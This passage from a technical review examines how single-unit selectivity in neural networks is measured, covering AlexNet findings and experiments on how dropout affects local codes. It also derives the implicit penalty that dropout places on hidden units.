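| 1.0 for class A, 0 for the rest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The middle two rows follow examples in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019). A unit that does not respond to nine-tenths of its category has a perfect mean index, while a unit that separates the category without error scores 0.06 because it also responds strongly to everything else. The mean index can therefore neither confirm nor rule out a local code.

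### Units that switch off for a category

A unit can also mark a category by having low activation. If its activation is between 0.1 and 0.2 for every bus and between 0.4 and 0.9 for everything else, a low value identifies a bus. The correct gap for such a unit is the lowest activation outside the category minus the highest activation inside it, which here is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

The 2018 paper by Gale and colleagues gives one formula for both kinds of unit:

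selectivity = min[ min(A) − max(not A), max(A) − min(not A) ]

This formula doesn't work as printed. The highest value in a group is never below the lowest, so max(A) − min(not A) can never be smaller than min(A) − max(not A), and the formula always returns the ordinary localist gap. It gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for the bus unit, and the same score for a useless unit whose activations run from 0.1 to 0.9 both for buses and for everything else.

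The mistake may be only in the printed formula. The paper's example of a switch-off unit has a score of about −0.2, which max(A) − min(not A) would give for a unit like the bus unit. But the paper counts a unit as a local code if its selectivity is above 0.05, so it is unclear whether the counts include switch-off units.

When Martin scored units in small networks for both switch-on and switch-off selectivity, 11% had their largest localist gap for a category that switched them off. One unit had an activation of 0 for every item in its category and 1 for every other item. On the mean index, 80% of units counted as switch-off units, but this figure is misleading because any category that never activates a unit automatically gets the maximum score. Martin recommends using the index only for categories that switch a unit on.

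### The comparison on AlexNet

Two studies applied several measures to the same units in AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012 that was trained to sort more than a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Its designers used dropout at a rate of 0.5 in layers fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 hidden units each. The layer before them, conv5, has 256 filters, each of which responds to one pattern anywhere in the picture.

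In the 2019 study, Gale and colleagues recorded 5,210 of these units while the network processed the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly. They added a less strict version of the localist test, which measures the share of a category's images that activate the unit more than any image outside the category. A local code scores 100%. The table gives the average scores, with precision calculated over the 100 images that activated each unit most strongly.

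| Layer | Units tested | Share of category above all other images | Precision | Mean index | Mean index for second-best category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 233 | under 0.25% | 9.6% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| fc6 | 2,738 | under 0.25% | 12.1% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| fc7 | 2,239 | under 0.25% | 15.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 |

None of the hidden units was a local code. A high mean index is weak evidence for a label because, on average, the second-best category scored almost as high as the best (last column). One unit in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans.

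In the follow-up, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), 1,487 of the 2,239 units in fc7 had a mean index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 over the 60 images that activated them most strongly. On the softer localist test, only 8% of Monarch butterfly images activated the best unit more strongly than every image from the other classes.

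Another Monarch unit, in fc6, shows the problem with using precision as a measure. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 were Monarchs, so it easily qualifies as an object detector by Zhou and colleagues' standard. But the network had correctly classified 1,241 Monarchs, and the other 1,182 were spread over the unit's whole range of activations, including 72 to which it did not respond at all.

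Maximum informedness has a different weakness, which is that a unit can score highly even when most of the images that activate it belong to other classes. The highest score for any unit was 0.91, again for Monarchs, yet Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above this unit's best threshold were not Monarchs. Their other figures allow at most 98%, because a score of 0.91 means that no more than 9% of the roughly 720,000 other images, or about 65,000, passed the threshold, compared with up to 1,241 Monarchs. Even at 98%, an image that activates the unit almost certainly shows something else, although it is about eleven times as likely to show a Monarch as a random photograph from the set.

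The absence of local codes does not rule out highly selective units. An output unit trained to respond only to goldfinches responded more strongly to 95.2% of goldfinch images than to any image of something else, yet it failed the localist test. With 720,000 chances for an exception, the test excludes units that almost anyone would call goldfinch units. The hidden units, however, did far worse than this output unit. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 does not guarantee local codes in a large network, although neither study compared its results with a version of AlexNet trained without dropout.

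Gale and colleagues also generated images that strongly activated each unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of volunteers said yes for 4.3% of units in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6. Even for these units, the object they named matched the category of the unit's most activating photograph only 34% of the time in conv5 and 23% in fc6.

### Floor and ceiling effects in small networks

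Martin compared the four measures on networks small enough to inspect unit by unit. The networks had one or four hidden layers, between 20 and 400 hidden units, and no dropout. Each was trained to identify ten handwritten digits, ten types of clothing, or three species of iris from four measurements of the flower. Of the 108 networks, 78 learned their task well enough to include, and these had 9,547 working units in total.

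The average score was 0.13 for the localist gap (counting negative gaps as zero), 0.77 for the mean index, 0.86 for precision and 0.79 for maximum informedness. The measures disagreed even more when Martin counted the units that scored above the thresholds other researchers use.

| Task | Units | Precision above 0.75 ("object detectors") | Any positive gap | Gap above 0.5 ("localist" in the 2014 study) |
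|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irises | 4,194 | 4,048 (97%) | 2,800 (67%) | 99 (2%) |
| Digits | 3,529 | 1,403 (40%) | 6 (under 1%) | 0 |
| Clothing | 1,824 | 590 (32%) | 6 (under 1%) | 0 |

Overall, 63% of the units qualify as object detectors and 1% as localist units. Martin found no natural break in the scores at any of these thresholds, and so treats selectivity as a matter of degree. The scores also depend heavily on the task. One species of iris is easy to tell from the other two by its petals alone, and Martin tested the iris networks on their training flowers.

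The localist gap has a floor effect. About 70% of units scored zero, including some that nearly separated a category and others that were not selective at all. The other measures have ceiling effects. One iris unit had a gap of 0.93 and one digit unit had a gap below 0.01, but both scored 1.0 on precision, the mean index and maximum informedness. A third unit, which responded to only one image in the test set, also scored 1.0 on precision and the mean index, but less than 0.01 on maximum informedness. Such units are common enough to distort an average, since 11% of units responded to at most 1% of items.

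Martin concludes that maximum informedness is the most reliable of the four measures, and suggests adding the localist gap to it so that the scale continues beyond perfect separation. This is reasonable for ten classes of equal size but less suitable for 1,000, as the Monarch unit shows, because even a low rate of false alarms then produces far more wrong images than right ones.

Doubling all of a unit's activations doubles its gap but leaves the other three scores unchanged. If dropout only made a unit's activations more extreme, a gap of 0.03 could become 0.06 and pass the 2018 threshold of 0.05, even though the unit would separate the category no better than before.

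### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures more systematically. They took units with a known category and either removed a random half of the category's images or added random outside images until the category had doubled in size. Either change makes the category a worse description of the unit, so a good measure should give a lower score. They required the score to drop for more than 90% of units in both tests.

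Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union. Intersection over union, the simplest, divides the number of images that are both in the category and above the threshold by the number that are at least one of these. The unit in the worked example scores 10/16, or 0.63, at its best threshold for class A. The Monarch unit with an informedness of 0.91 scores no more than 0.04, because so few of the images above its threshold are Monarchs.

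When Oikarinen and colleagues added extra images to the category, precision over the images that activate the unit most strongly never fell. (They call this measure recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.) It therefore cannot detect a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to pets. When they removed half the category, the difference between the two means, which is the numerator of the mean index, fell for only about 60% of units, so it often misses a label that is too narrow. A measure they call inverse balanced accuracy, which is informedness at a fixed threshold on a different scale, has the same weakness. On either measure, a unit that responds to all dogs can score almost as well for "retriever" as for "dog", because the other dogs are a tiny share of the images that are not retrievers.

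The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Morcos and colleagues compared networks with and without batch normalisation, a method that rescales activations during training. With batch normalisation, units had a lower mean selectivity index but higher mutual information with the categories. They were less selective for one category but more informative about several.

### The choice of test images and categories

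Adding test images can reduce the localist gap, by lowering the minimum inside the category or raising the maximum outside it, but can never increase it. A count of local codes based on a few hundred patterns is therefore not comparable with one based on 721,536 photographs. Gale and colleagues (2018) used artificial patterns so that they could test each network on everything it had to tell apart. They say that experimenters and reviewers must decide what range of data is reasonable, a problem that also limits recordings from the brain.

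Leaving out some images can also raise the scores. The AlexNet studies and Martin's thesis both excluded images that the network had misclassified, which for AlexNet were more than a third of the collection. Units that respond to the wrong category may contribute to these mistakes, so the scores probably overstate the units' selectivity. How the inputs are sampled can also make a good measure unreliable. Correlation passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on randomly chosen inputs, but it failed the test with extra images when half of the sample was made up of the inputs that activated the unit most strongly.

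Changing the categories can move the scores in different directions, even when the unit and the images stay the same. Suppose class A in the worked example is buses and the six images with an activation of 1.0 are all trams. If the investigator merges the two classes into "vehicles", the unit responds to 16 of 20 vehicles and to nothing else. Its precision rises from 0.4 to 1.0 and its mean index from 0.8 to 1.0. Its localist gap rises only from −0.4 to 0, because four trams still don't activate it. Its maximum informedness falls from 0.93 to 0.8, because it responded to every bus but responds to only four-fifths of the vehicles.

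This happens with real units too. Volunteers saw dogs in the images generated for one conv5 filter in AlexNet. Its most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but its best category on the mean index was "monitor". ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds, so a perfect dog detector could not be a local code for any single category.

Martin describes a unit that responds to pet collars in a network that learns to distinguish cats, dogs and mice. The unit would have low selectivity for all three classes, even though "pet collars" would be a very clear label for it. Researchers can test every class in a dataset but can never list every feature that a unit might respond to, so a low score for the classes doesn't establish that a unit is unreadable.

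### Which measures support which claims

Precision over the images that most activate a unit can show only that the unit is interpretable in the weakest sense, that someone can describe what excites it most. Newer measures that use only the strongest responses have the same limit. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) scores how clearly the 50 image patches that most activate a unit fall into separate groups. This can reveal several meanings among the strongest responses, but not among the weaker ones. Part of the score is also doubtful, because it tests whether the groups are real against a baseline made by rotating all the data points together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged.

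The stronger claim, that a label predicts the unit's response to new inputs, requires a measure that counts both the images in the category that don't activate the unit and the images outside the category that do. Intersection over union and correlation do this when computed on new images. A positive localist gap would be even better evidence, but a label can still be useful if the gap is negative. Inferring the category from the unit's activity, as in Gale and colleagues' definition, requires only that nearly all the images that activate the unit belong to the category, even if other images in the category don't activate it. At a high enough threshold, the fc6 Monarch unit meets this requirement, with about 5% of Monarchs activating it.

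All of these measures depend only on a unit's activations, so they cannot show that the network uses the unit in the way its label suggests.

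## Small networks trained with and without dropout

In their 2018 experiment, Gale and colleagues wanted to count local codes at different dropout rates. They needed inputs whose structure they knew in advance and networks small enough to train hundreds of them, so they generated their own data. Each input is a string of 500 ones and zeros, and each class is a rule for generating such strings.

### Classes built around a shared block

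The standard dataset has ten classes. Each class has a prototype with ones in its own block of 50 positions and zeros in the other 450. To make a member of the class, the researchers kept the block and filled the other positions with a random pattern containing 150 ones. On average, two members of the same class differ in 200 positions, and two members of different classes differ in about 244.

The researchers generated 50 members per class and trained networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units to classify them. The output layer had 50 units, and each class had its own output pattern with 25 units on. They chose this distributed output because an output layer with one unit per class is itself a local code and might have induced local codes in the hidden layer. Training lasted 45,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and every network reached 100% accuracy on its training patterns.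 A hidden unit counted as a local code if its localist gap was above 0.05.

The shared block makes it easy for a hidden unit to become a local code. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 for each position in the first class's block and 0 for all the others. Its total input is 50 for every member of that class. In members of the other classes, about a third of those positions contain a one by chance, so the total is about 17 and rarely above 27. Any threshold between 27 and 50 separates the class from the others.

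Random starting weights would almost never produce such a unit. By a rough calculation, the weights for one block would have to sum to a value more than ten standard deviations from the mean. Untrained networks already had many of the word-selective units found in Martin's memory experiments, but the local codes in this experiment must come from training.

### The counts at each dropout rate

Gale and colleagues trained between 220 and 310 networks at each of five dropout rates and counted the local codes in each network.

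| Dropout rate | Networks | Mean number of local codes | Standard deviation | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8 | 34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4 | 29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7 | 41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15 | 57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0 | 125 |

The researchers conclude that local codes become more common as dropout increases, but almost all of the increase comes above 50%. Compared with no dropout, the mean is about two units lower at 20% and only about two units higher at 50%. The fall at 20% is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The mean is nearly double its no-dropout level at 70% and four times that level at 90%. Martin, the second author, later summarised the result as a small reduction at 20% and a dramatic increase at 70% and 90%.

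Gale and colleagues note that people generally use dropout rates between 20% and 50%, because higher rates slow down training. So the experiment gives little reason to expect more local codes from dropout at the usual rates.

The number of local codes also varied widely among networks trained at the same dropout rate. At 90%, one network had 125 and at least one had none. The highest count without dropout was 34, about the same as the average at 70%. At several rates, the distribution of counts seemed to have more than one peak, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the networks had settled on different kinds of solution.

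With only ten classes, 73.8 local codes is an average of more than seven per class, so many of these units must be duplicates. Gale and colleagues suggest that duplicates protect a network against the noise that dropout adds. They don't report how many classes had at least one local code, so a high count could mean a few units for every class or dozens for a few classes. They also don't give the size of the hidden layer in the dropout runs. 73.8 units would be about 15% of a 500-unit layer but only about 7% of a 1,000-unit layer.

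Some of the increase might also come from small existing gaps that dropout widened past the 0.05 threshold. Most units counted as local codes were above the threshold by some margin, but the researchers don't say how many others had a gap between 0 and 0.05. Counting all positive gaps at each dropout rate would settle this.

Training time complicates the results too, because Gale and colleagues describe its effect inconsistently. They write that the number of selective units stopped changing once a network reached 100% accuracy, but also that more local codes emerge with longer training. All the networks trained for the same number of epochs, and those with heavy dropout learned more slowly. If longer training does add local codes, slower learning could help to explain the dip at 20%, but not the rise at 70% and 90%, where learning was slower still.

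### Local codes depend on a shared feature

Gale and colleagues also varied the data, without dropout, to find out why local codes appear at all. In one set of runs they corrupted the shared block by switching off a random share P of its ones, choosing different ones for each member. For networks with 500 hidden units, this curve fitted the average number of local codes closely, up to P = 0.4:

local codes = 20.6 − 30.7 × √P

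Corrupting a tenth of the block cut the number from about 21 to 11, and corrupting two-fifths cut it to about one. Networks with 1,000 hidden units showed nearly the same decline.

Even at P = 0.4, the block contains 60% ones, compared with a third elsewhere. A unit that added up the ones in a block would get 30 from every member of its class and rarely more than 27 from anything else, so it could still be a local code. The networks solved the task without such units, so training doesn't produce a local code just because one is possible.

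Local codes also became much more common when the random part of each string contained fewer ones, which made the block stand out, and more common when each class had fewer members. The number of local codes was highest with about 1,000 hidden units and their share of the layer was highest with about 500, but they usually made up no more than a tenth of it. Rectified linear units produced slightly more local codes than sigmoid units.

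Gale and colleagues conclude from these results that local codes arise when the members of a class share a feature that the network can use as a shortcut. They would expect few local codes in the early layers of a deep network, where the data do not yet contain features common to a whole class.

### Martin's tests of the explanation

Martin's thesis tested a more general version of this idea, that units become more selective when members of a class resemble one another more than they resemble members of other classes. Some researchers had predicted the opposite, reasoning that a network has to treat items individually when similarity is a poor guide to the correct answer, and that selective units would help it do so.

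Martin's first experiment also used 500-number inputs and ten classes of 50 members, but had one output unit per class. Martin controlled how similar the inputs were within and between classes, then trained 1,080 networks with between 10 and 500 hidden units. All reached 100% accuracy on their training data. The table gives their average maximum informedness, which is 1 when a threshold separates one class perfectly.

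| Similarity within classes | Similarity between classes | Average training epochs | Average maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 306 | 0.81 |
| Medium | Low | 323 | 0.74 |
| High | Medium | 356 | 0.73 |
| High | High | 435 | 0.65 |
| Medium | Medium | 386 | 0.63 |
| Low | Low | 377 | 0.58 |

In the datasets in the last three rows, members of a class are no more like one another than like members of other classes. The networks trained on these datasets had the least selective units and took the longest to train. Selectivity may therefore reflect how easy a task is as much as whether members of a class share a feature. Martin accepts this and suggests that the result may also be stated as "selectivity is highest for the easiest datasets".

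In a second experiment, Martin made the members of some classes more alike than those of others within the same dataset. The ten classes ranked almost identically by selectivity and by how much more similar their members were to one another than to other classes (a rank correlation of 0.99). More than a quarter of all units responded most selectively to the class whose members were most alike. In one network with ten hidden units, nine of them active, no unit responded most selectively to any of four classes, yet the network classified every member of those classes correctly. It must have recognised them from the combined activity of units that favoured other classes.

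The other two experiments used handwritten digits and networks with four hidden layers. Martin first shuffled the labels of some classes, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 0 or 1 at random. Average maximum informedness fell from 0.50 with the original labels to 0.45 with two digits shuffled, 0.42 with five and 0.29 with eight. The shuffled digits also had lower selectivity than the unshuffled ones in the same networks.

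The size of the last drop is hard to interpret because many of the smaller networks failed to learn the shuffled labels. With eight digits shuffled, networks with 500 hidden units reached 100% accuracy, but those with 48 averaged 34%. Martin measured selectivity only on correctly classified images and averaged it over all the network sizes.

Martin then did the reverse and gave some digits a perfect shared feature. In every image of a chosen digit, four pixels at the top edge, in a position unique to that digit, had the value 1. Average maximum informedness was 0.52 without these marks, 0.57 when two digits had them, 0.60 with five, 0.57 with eight and 0.55 with all ten. The marks made units more selective, but the average peaked at five marked digits, and Martin has no explanation for this.

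These results support Gale and colleagues' view that shared features make units more selective, but they also show that a shared feature may rarely produce local codes. Across all the networks in the last experiment, only 12 of 30,231 units separated a digit perfectly from the others, although a unit that responded to one digit's four pixels would have done so. Martin did not vary dropout in any of the four experiments, so they can't show whether dropout strengthens the effect of a shared feature or works in some other way.

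### One output unit per class

When Gale and colleagues replaced the 50-unit output patterns with one output unit per class, very few local codes appeared in the hidden layer. They suggest that a network benefits from having a few local codes somewhere, and has less need to learn its own if the output layer already provides them. They therefore predict that local codes are "highly unlikely" in the last hidden layer of a deep network.

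Most image classifiers have one output unit per class, so this result limits how far the dropout findings apply to them. All the dropout runs used the distributed output. If heavy dropout increases the number of local codes only with that kind of output, the finding has little relevance to ordinary classifiers. The study did not test this by training the same networks at a dropout rate of 90% with one output unit per class.

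Using one output unit per class does not always prevent local codes. Martin's iris networks had one output unit per class and still had many positive gaps. The network with nine active hidden units had three with localist gaps of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.15, all of which would have passed the 2018 threshold. But these were easy tasks or very small networks, and positive gaps were rare when Martin's networks classified ordinary digits or clothing.

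In 2018, Gale and colleagues thought that local codes might appear in the middle and higher layers of deep networks, though not in the last hidden layer. In 2020 they reported finding none in any of the three AlexNet layers they tested, which supports only part of their predictions. AlexNet used a dropout rate of 50%, which had barely changed the number of local codes in the small networks, so the AlexNet finding doesn't contradict the dropout result, but it isn't evidence that the result extends to photographs. No direct replication of the 2018 dropout experiment seems to have appeared.

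The last hidden layer looks different under the less strict criterion that a unit responds mainly to one class. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks trained on handwritten digits with either label noise, which deliberately mislabels some training examples, or label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label. Most units in the last hidden layer responded mainly to one digit after training. These units need not be local codes, because a unit that responds mainly to 7s can still respond to an occasional 1. But the result suggests that units in this layer can be strongly associated with a class even when the output has one unit per class, and that noise in the labels, like noise in the units, can encourage this.

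Dropout could also make a layer better at separating classes without making any single unit selective. *Categorical Perception* (2020) compared how well a network's layers separated categories with and without dropout. It found that separation increased even without dropout, although dropout helped. The comparison measured the activity of whole layers, and a layer can separate two categories perfectly even if every unit in it responds to both.

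### Generalisation, over-training and blue skies

Every network in the 2018 experiment classified its 500 training patterns perfectly, and Gale and colleagues counted local codes on those same patterns. The recipe can produce vastly more patterns, since there are about 10¹²³ ways to place 150 ones in 450 positions. New members of each class would have been easy to generate, and testing the networks on them would have shown how well the networks generalised and whether the local codes still separated the classes. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the network with 125 local codes would classify new patterns better or worse than the one with none.

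The researchers left open whether local codes accompany good generalisation or over-training, and their results are mixed. Local codes were more common when each class had fewer examples. This fits the idea that they are a symptom of over-training, because a small set of examples is more likely to have something in common by accident. But local codes also became more common with high levels of dropout, which is a method for reducing overfitting.

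The answer may depend on which shared feature a unit detects. Gale and colleagues contrast their example of blue sky and tanks with a network that learns that eyes imply a face, which could help it classify new pictures. A unit for blue sky and a unit for tanks can have the same localist gap until someone tests them on pictures that contain only one of the two. The artificial data contain no such misleading feature. The block of ones alone defines the class, so a unit that detects the block correctly detects the class.

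Martin's marked digits come closer to the tank problem, with the four pixels corresponding to the blue sky and the shape of the digit to the tank. The pixels identified the digit in every marked image but had nothing to do with its shape. The networks evidently used them, since average training time fell from 701 epochs with no marks to 281 when all ten digits were marked. Martin warns that the marks may have stopped the networks from learning to recognise the digits themselves. The rise in selectivity may therefore have come from units that detect four pixels rather than a digit. Martin recorded the units' activations on the same marked images used for training, where a detector for the digit 7 and a detector for the pixels that mark it would get the same score. Putting the pixels for 7 on an image of a 3 would distinguish the two detectors.

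## Mathematical and toy models of what dropout rewards

Gale and colleagues found many more local codes at dropout rates of 70% and 90%, and suggested a simple reason why dropout might favour them. At a dropout rate of 20%, a local code is left intact 80% of the time, while a feature that depends on five units is left intact only 33% of the time, because all five have to be present. But this comparison ignores how much damage is done when a unit is dropped, which in most training matters more than how often the code is left intact.

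### Survival and variance

Suppose a feature should add 1 to an output, and n units each supply an equal share. Dropout at rate r either removes a unit's share or, with the usual rescaling, multiplies it by 1/(1 − r). The average total stays at 1. The variance, which is the average squared distance from 1, is

variance = r / ((1 − r) × n)

At a dropout rate of 20%, a single unit supplies 1.25 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.25. If five units share the output equally, each supplies 0.25 when present, so losing one leaves a total of 1. The variance with five units falls to 0.05.

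| Units sharing the feature | Chance that none is missing | Chance that at least half remain | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 64% | 96% | 0.125 |
| 5 | 33% | 94% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 11% | 99% | 0.025 |

Which column matters depends on the loss, the formula that scores the network's errors during training. Under squared error, the expected loss is the squared error of the average output plus the variance, so spreading the feature helps by lowering the variance. The chance that no unit is missing matters only if the output is useless without the complete set. If half of the units are enough, spreading helps again. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. Cross-entropy is convex in the sums that enter the output layer, so spreading a fixed total evenly over more units also lowers the expected loss.

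The survival argument therefore gives the wrong answer for the common losses. The variance formula does help explain why Gale and colleagues found so many duplicates at high dropout rates. Keeping the variance at 0.05 takes five units at a dropout rate of 20%, 20 at 50% and 180 at 90%. But at a given dropout rate, the variance depends only on the number of units, so five copies of a "bus" unit have the same variance for buses as five units that also respond to other things.

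### A penalty that equalises the units

To compare these two arrangements, the calculation has to cover several features at once. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, do this for a network with one hidden layer and no activation function, trained with squared error. Let vᵢ be the list of weights into unit i and uᵢ the list of weights out of it. With dropout, the output for an input x is

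output = Σ (mᵢ / (1 − r)) × (vᵢ·x) × uᵢ

where mᵢ is 0 if dropout removes the unit and 1 if it does not, and vᵢ·x is the unit's activation. Averaged over the masks, this equals the output of the full network. The factor mᵢ/(1 − r) has a variance of r/(1 − r), which Mianjy and colleagues call λ. Dropout removes each unit independently, so the variances add up:

variance of the output = λ Σ (vᵢ·x)² ‖uᵢ‖²

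Here ‖uᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in the list. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, the average of (vᵢ·x)² is ‖vᵢ‖². The expected loss under dropout is then

ordinary loss + λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖² ‖vᵢ‖²

Training with dropout thus amounts to training without it but with an added penalty. The penalty's weight λ is 0.25 at a dropout rate of 20%, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%.

The product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ measures how much the output depends on unit i, and the penalty is the sum of the squares of these products. If the products have a fixed total, the penalty is smallest when they are all equal. Mianjy and colleagues prove that any function such a network can compute can be computed with equal products for every unit, and that every optimal network has equal products. In a test with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences between units disappeared during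 training, and disappeared faster at higher dropout rates.

### The cost of local and mixed codes

The effect on local codes is easiest to calculate when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are the same, a case that Mianjy and colleagues treat separately. The penalty is then λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖⁴. Suppose the network must reproduce two features, each multiplied by a given strength. A feature's strength equals the sum of its squared weights over all the units. The table lists the penalty, without the common factor λ, for several codes that compute exactly the same function.

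| Strengths | Units | Code | ‖uᵢ‖² for each unit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | One unit per feature, two unused | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | Two copies of each feature | 0.5 each | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | Every unit mixes both features | 0.5 each | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 2 | One unit per feature | 4, 1 | 17 |
| 4 and 1 | 2 | Both units mix both features | 2.5 each | 12.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 | Three copies of the strong feature, one of the weak | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33, 1 | 6.33 |
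| 4 and 1 | 4 | Every unit mixes both features | 1.25 each | 6.25 |
| 4 and 1 | 5 | Four copies of the strong feature, one of the weak | 1 each | 5 |
| 4 and 1 | 5 | Every unit mixes both features | 1 each | 5 |

In the mixed code for two equal features, the four units have weights of (½, ½), (½, ½), (½, −½) and (½, −½). An observer could not label any of them with a single feature, yet the code's loss is no higher than that of a code with two clean copies of each feature. In this model, dropout rewards redundancy whether or not the redundant units are local.

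When the features differ in strength, the penalty can favour mixing. With only two units, a local code gives one unit four times the load of the other, and mixing evens this out. The local code's disadvantage shrinks as the number of units grows, and it disappears when the features' strengths divide into whole numbers of equal shares, as with five units. A wide layer can therefore have an almost perfectly balanced local code, but the penalty still doesn't favour that code over a mixed one.

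These calculations also show that dropout can create a privileged basis without aligning features with individual units. Rotating the hidden layer of this network can change the loss under dropout, so the basis is privileged, but features need not line up with it. For two units and strengths of 4 and 1, the penalty favours a code at 45 degrees to the units' directions.

Mianjy and colleagues prove that with tied weights even the local minima, where training could get stuck, are equalised at any dropout rate above zero. The model therefore has no threshold that would explain why the number of local codes in the 2018 experiment rose mainly at dropout rates above 50%.

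### Weak features can disappear

The table assumes a fixed function, but a network trained with dropout can also reduce the penalty by weakening its features. Mianjy and colleagues derive the best compromise, which subtracts the same amount from every feature's strength and removes any feature that would fall below zero. For the example with five units and strengths of 4 and 1, their formula gives these results.

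| Dropout rate | λ | Remaining strength of the strong feature | Remaining strength of the weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 3.77 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.29 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.43 | 0 |

At 20%, the strengths are no longer in the ratio of 4 to 1, so four copies and one copy no longer balance exactly, and a slightly mixed code has a lower loss. Above 62.5%, the weak feature disappears and all five units represent the strong one. Every unit then responds to a single feature only because the network has lost the other, so a count of clean units would rise as the network became less capable. This is unlikely to explain the 2018 result, since those networks classified all their training patterns correctly, but it is a reason to report accuracy alongside any count of readable units.

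### What changes with nonlinear units

Mianjy and colleagues left rectified linear units for future work. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, derive a penalty for networks with any activation function, provided that dropout applies to the last hidden layer, the loss is squared error and there is one output. For N training examples, it is

penalty = (λ / 2N) Σ Σ (outgoing weight × activation)²

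where the sums run over all examples and all units in the layer. They checked the formula by training networks with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Networks trained with the penalty but no dropout had about the same test accuracy as networks trained with dropout, over 88%. With neither, accuracy was 79%.

The formula implies that specialised units can be a disadvantage. Suppose the network's single output should be 1 for any vehicle, and the training examples are a bus and a tram. If one unit responds only to the bus and another only to the tram, each contributes 1, and the squared contributions add up to 2. If both units respond to both vehicles and contribute a half each time, the four squared contributions are a quarter each and add up to 1. Dropout therefore favours two "vehicle" units over a "bus" unit and a "tram" unit, because the network does not have to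 tell the bus from the tram.

The result is different if each feature has its own output. With two equally strong features that never occur together, four hidden units, and activations that cannot be negative (as with rectified linear or sigmoid units), the fully mixed code from the table is impossible, because two of its units would have negative activations for the second feature. A local code with two copies of each feature still has a cost of 1, while a code with two shared units and one specialised unit per feature has a cost of at least 1.33.

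Every code in which a unit responds to both features has a penalty above 1. To reach 1, each unit's outgoing weights must be proportional to its responses to the features. A unit that responded to both would therefore add to the wrong output, and no other unit could cancel this because none would have a negative weight. So activations that cannot be negative break the tie in favour of local codes, at least when the hidden layer can compute whatever responses are needed and the outputs have no constant term.

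Gale and colleagues tested dropout only with overlapping output patterns, but the calculation suggests that it could also produce local codes when each class has its own output unit. The argument is weaker for overlapping patterns, because a hidden unit that responds to two classes can contribute to the outputs they share. The effect is evidently not enough to produce local codes in large classifiers, since AlexNet had one output unit per class, rectified linear units and 50% dropout, but no local codes in the hidden layers tested.

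Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, show that the dropout penalty can be negative in networks with several nonlinear layers. In their example, all the weights are 1, the inputs are 1 and −1, and the correct output is 8. The inputs cancel, so the full network outputs 0 and has a squared error of 64. When dropout at 50% removes only the negative input, rescaling doubles the positive input and then both hidden activations, and the output is 8. The average squared error over all the masks is 54, which is 10 lower than the error without dropout.

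Helmbold and Long's main result concerns a network that should output 1 when all its inputs are 1, and 0 when they are all 0. Positive weights are enough for this. But if 50% dropout also removes inputs, the number remaining varies from one training step to the next. They describe a block of hidden units that removes most of this variation. The first unit responds if the first input is present, the second if the second input is present and the first is missing, and so on. Exactly one unit therefore responds unless all the inputs are missing.

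The block needs negative weights. Helmbold and Long prove that every network that minimises the expected loss has at least one negative weight if there are more than 18 inputs and enough hidden units. They consider this a form of co-adaptation, which dropout was supposed to discourage. They also warn that a wide layer may use part of its capacity to control the noise from dropout instead of learning patterns in the data. The second unit in the block shows how this would affect interpretation. It has a precise label, "second input present, first missing", but it is there to deal with dropout. After training, when all the inputs arrive, it never responds to the pattern it was trained on.

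Mianjy and colleagues, like Helmbold and Long, note that doubling the weights into a layer and halving the weights out of it does not change the dropout penalty. For linear or rectified linear units, this rescaling doubles the localist gap, so the penalty does not determine whether a positive gap exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.05.

### Condensation onto shared directions

Zhang and Xu also found that dropout makes the input weights of many units line up in the same few directions, an effect they call condensation. Rectified linear units whose weights and bias point in the same direction are active for exactly the same inputs, and their outputs differ only in scale, so they represent the same feature.

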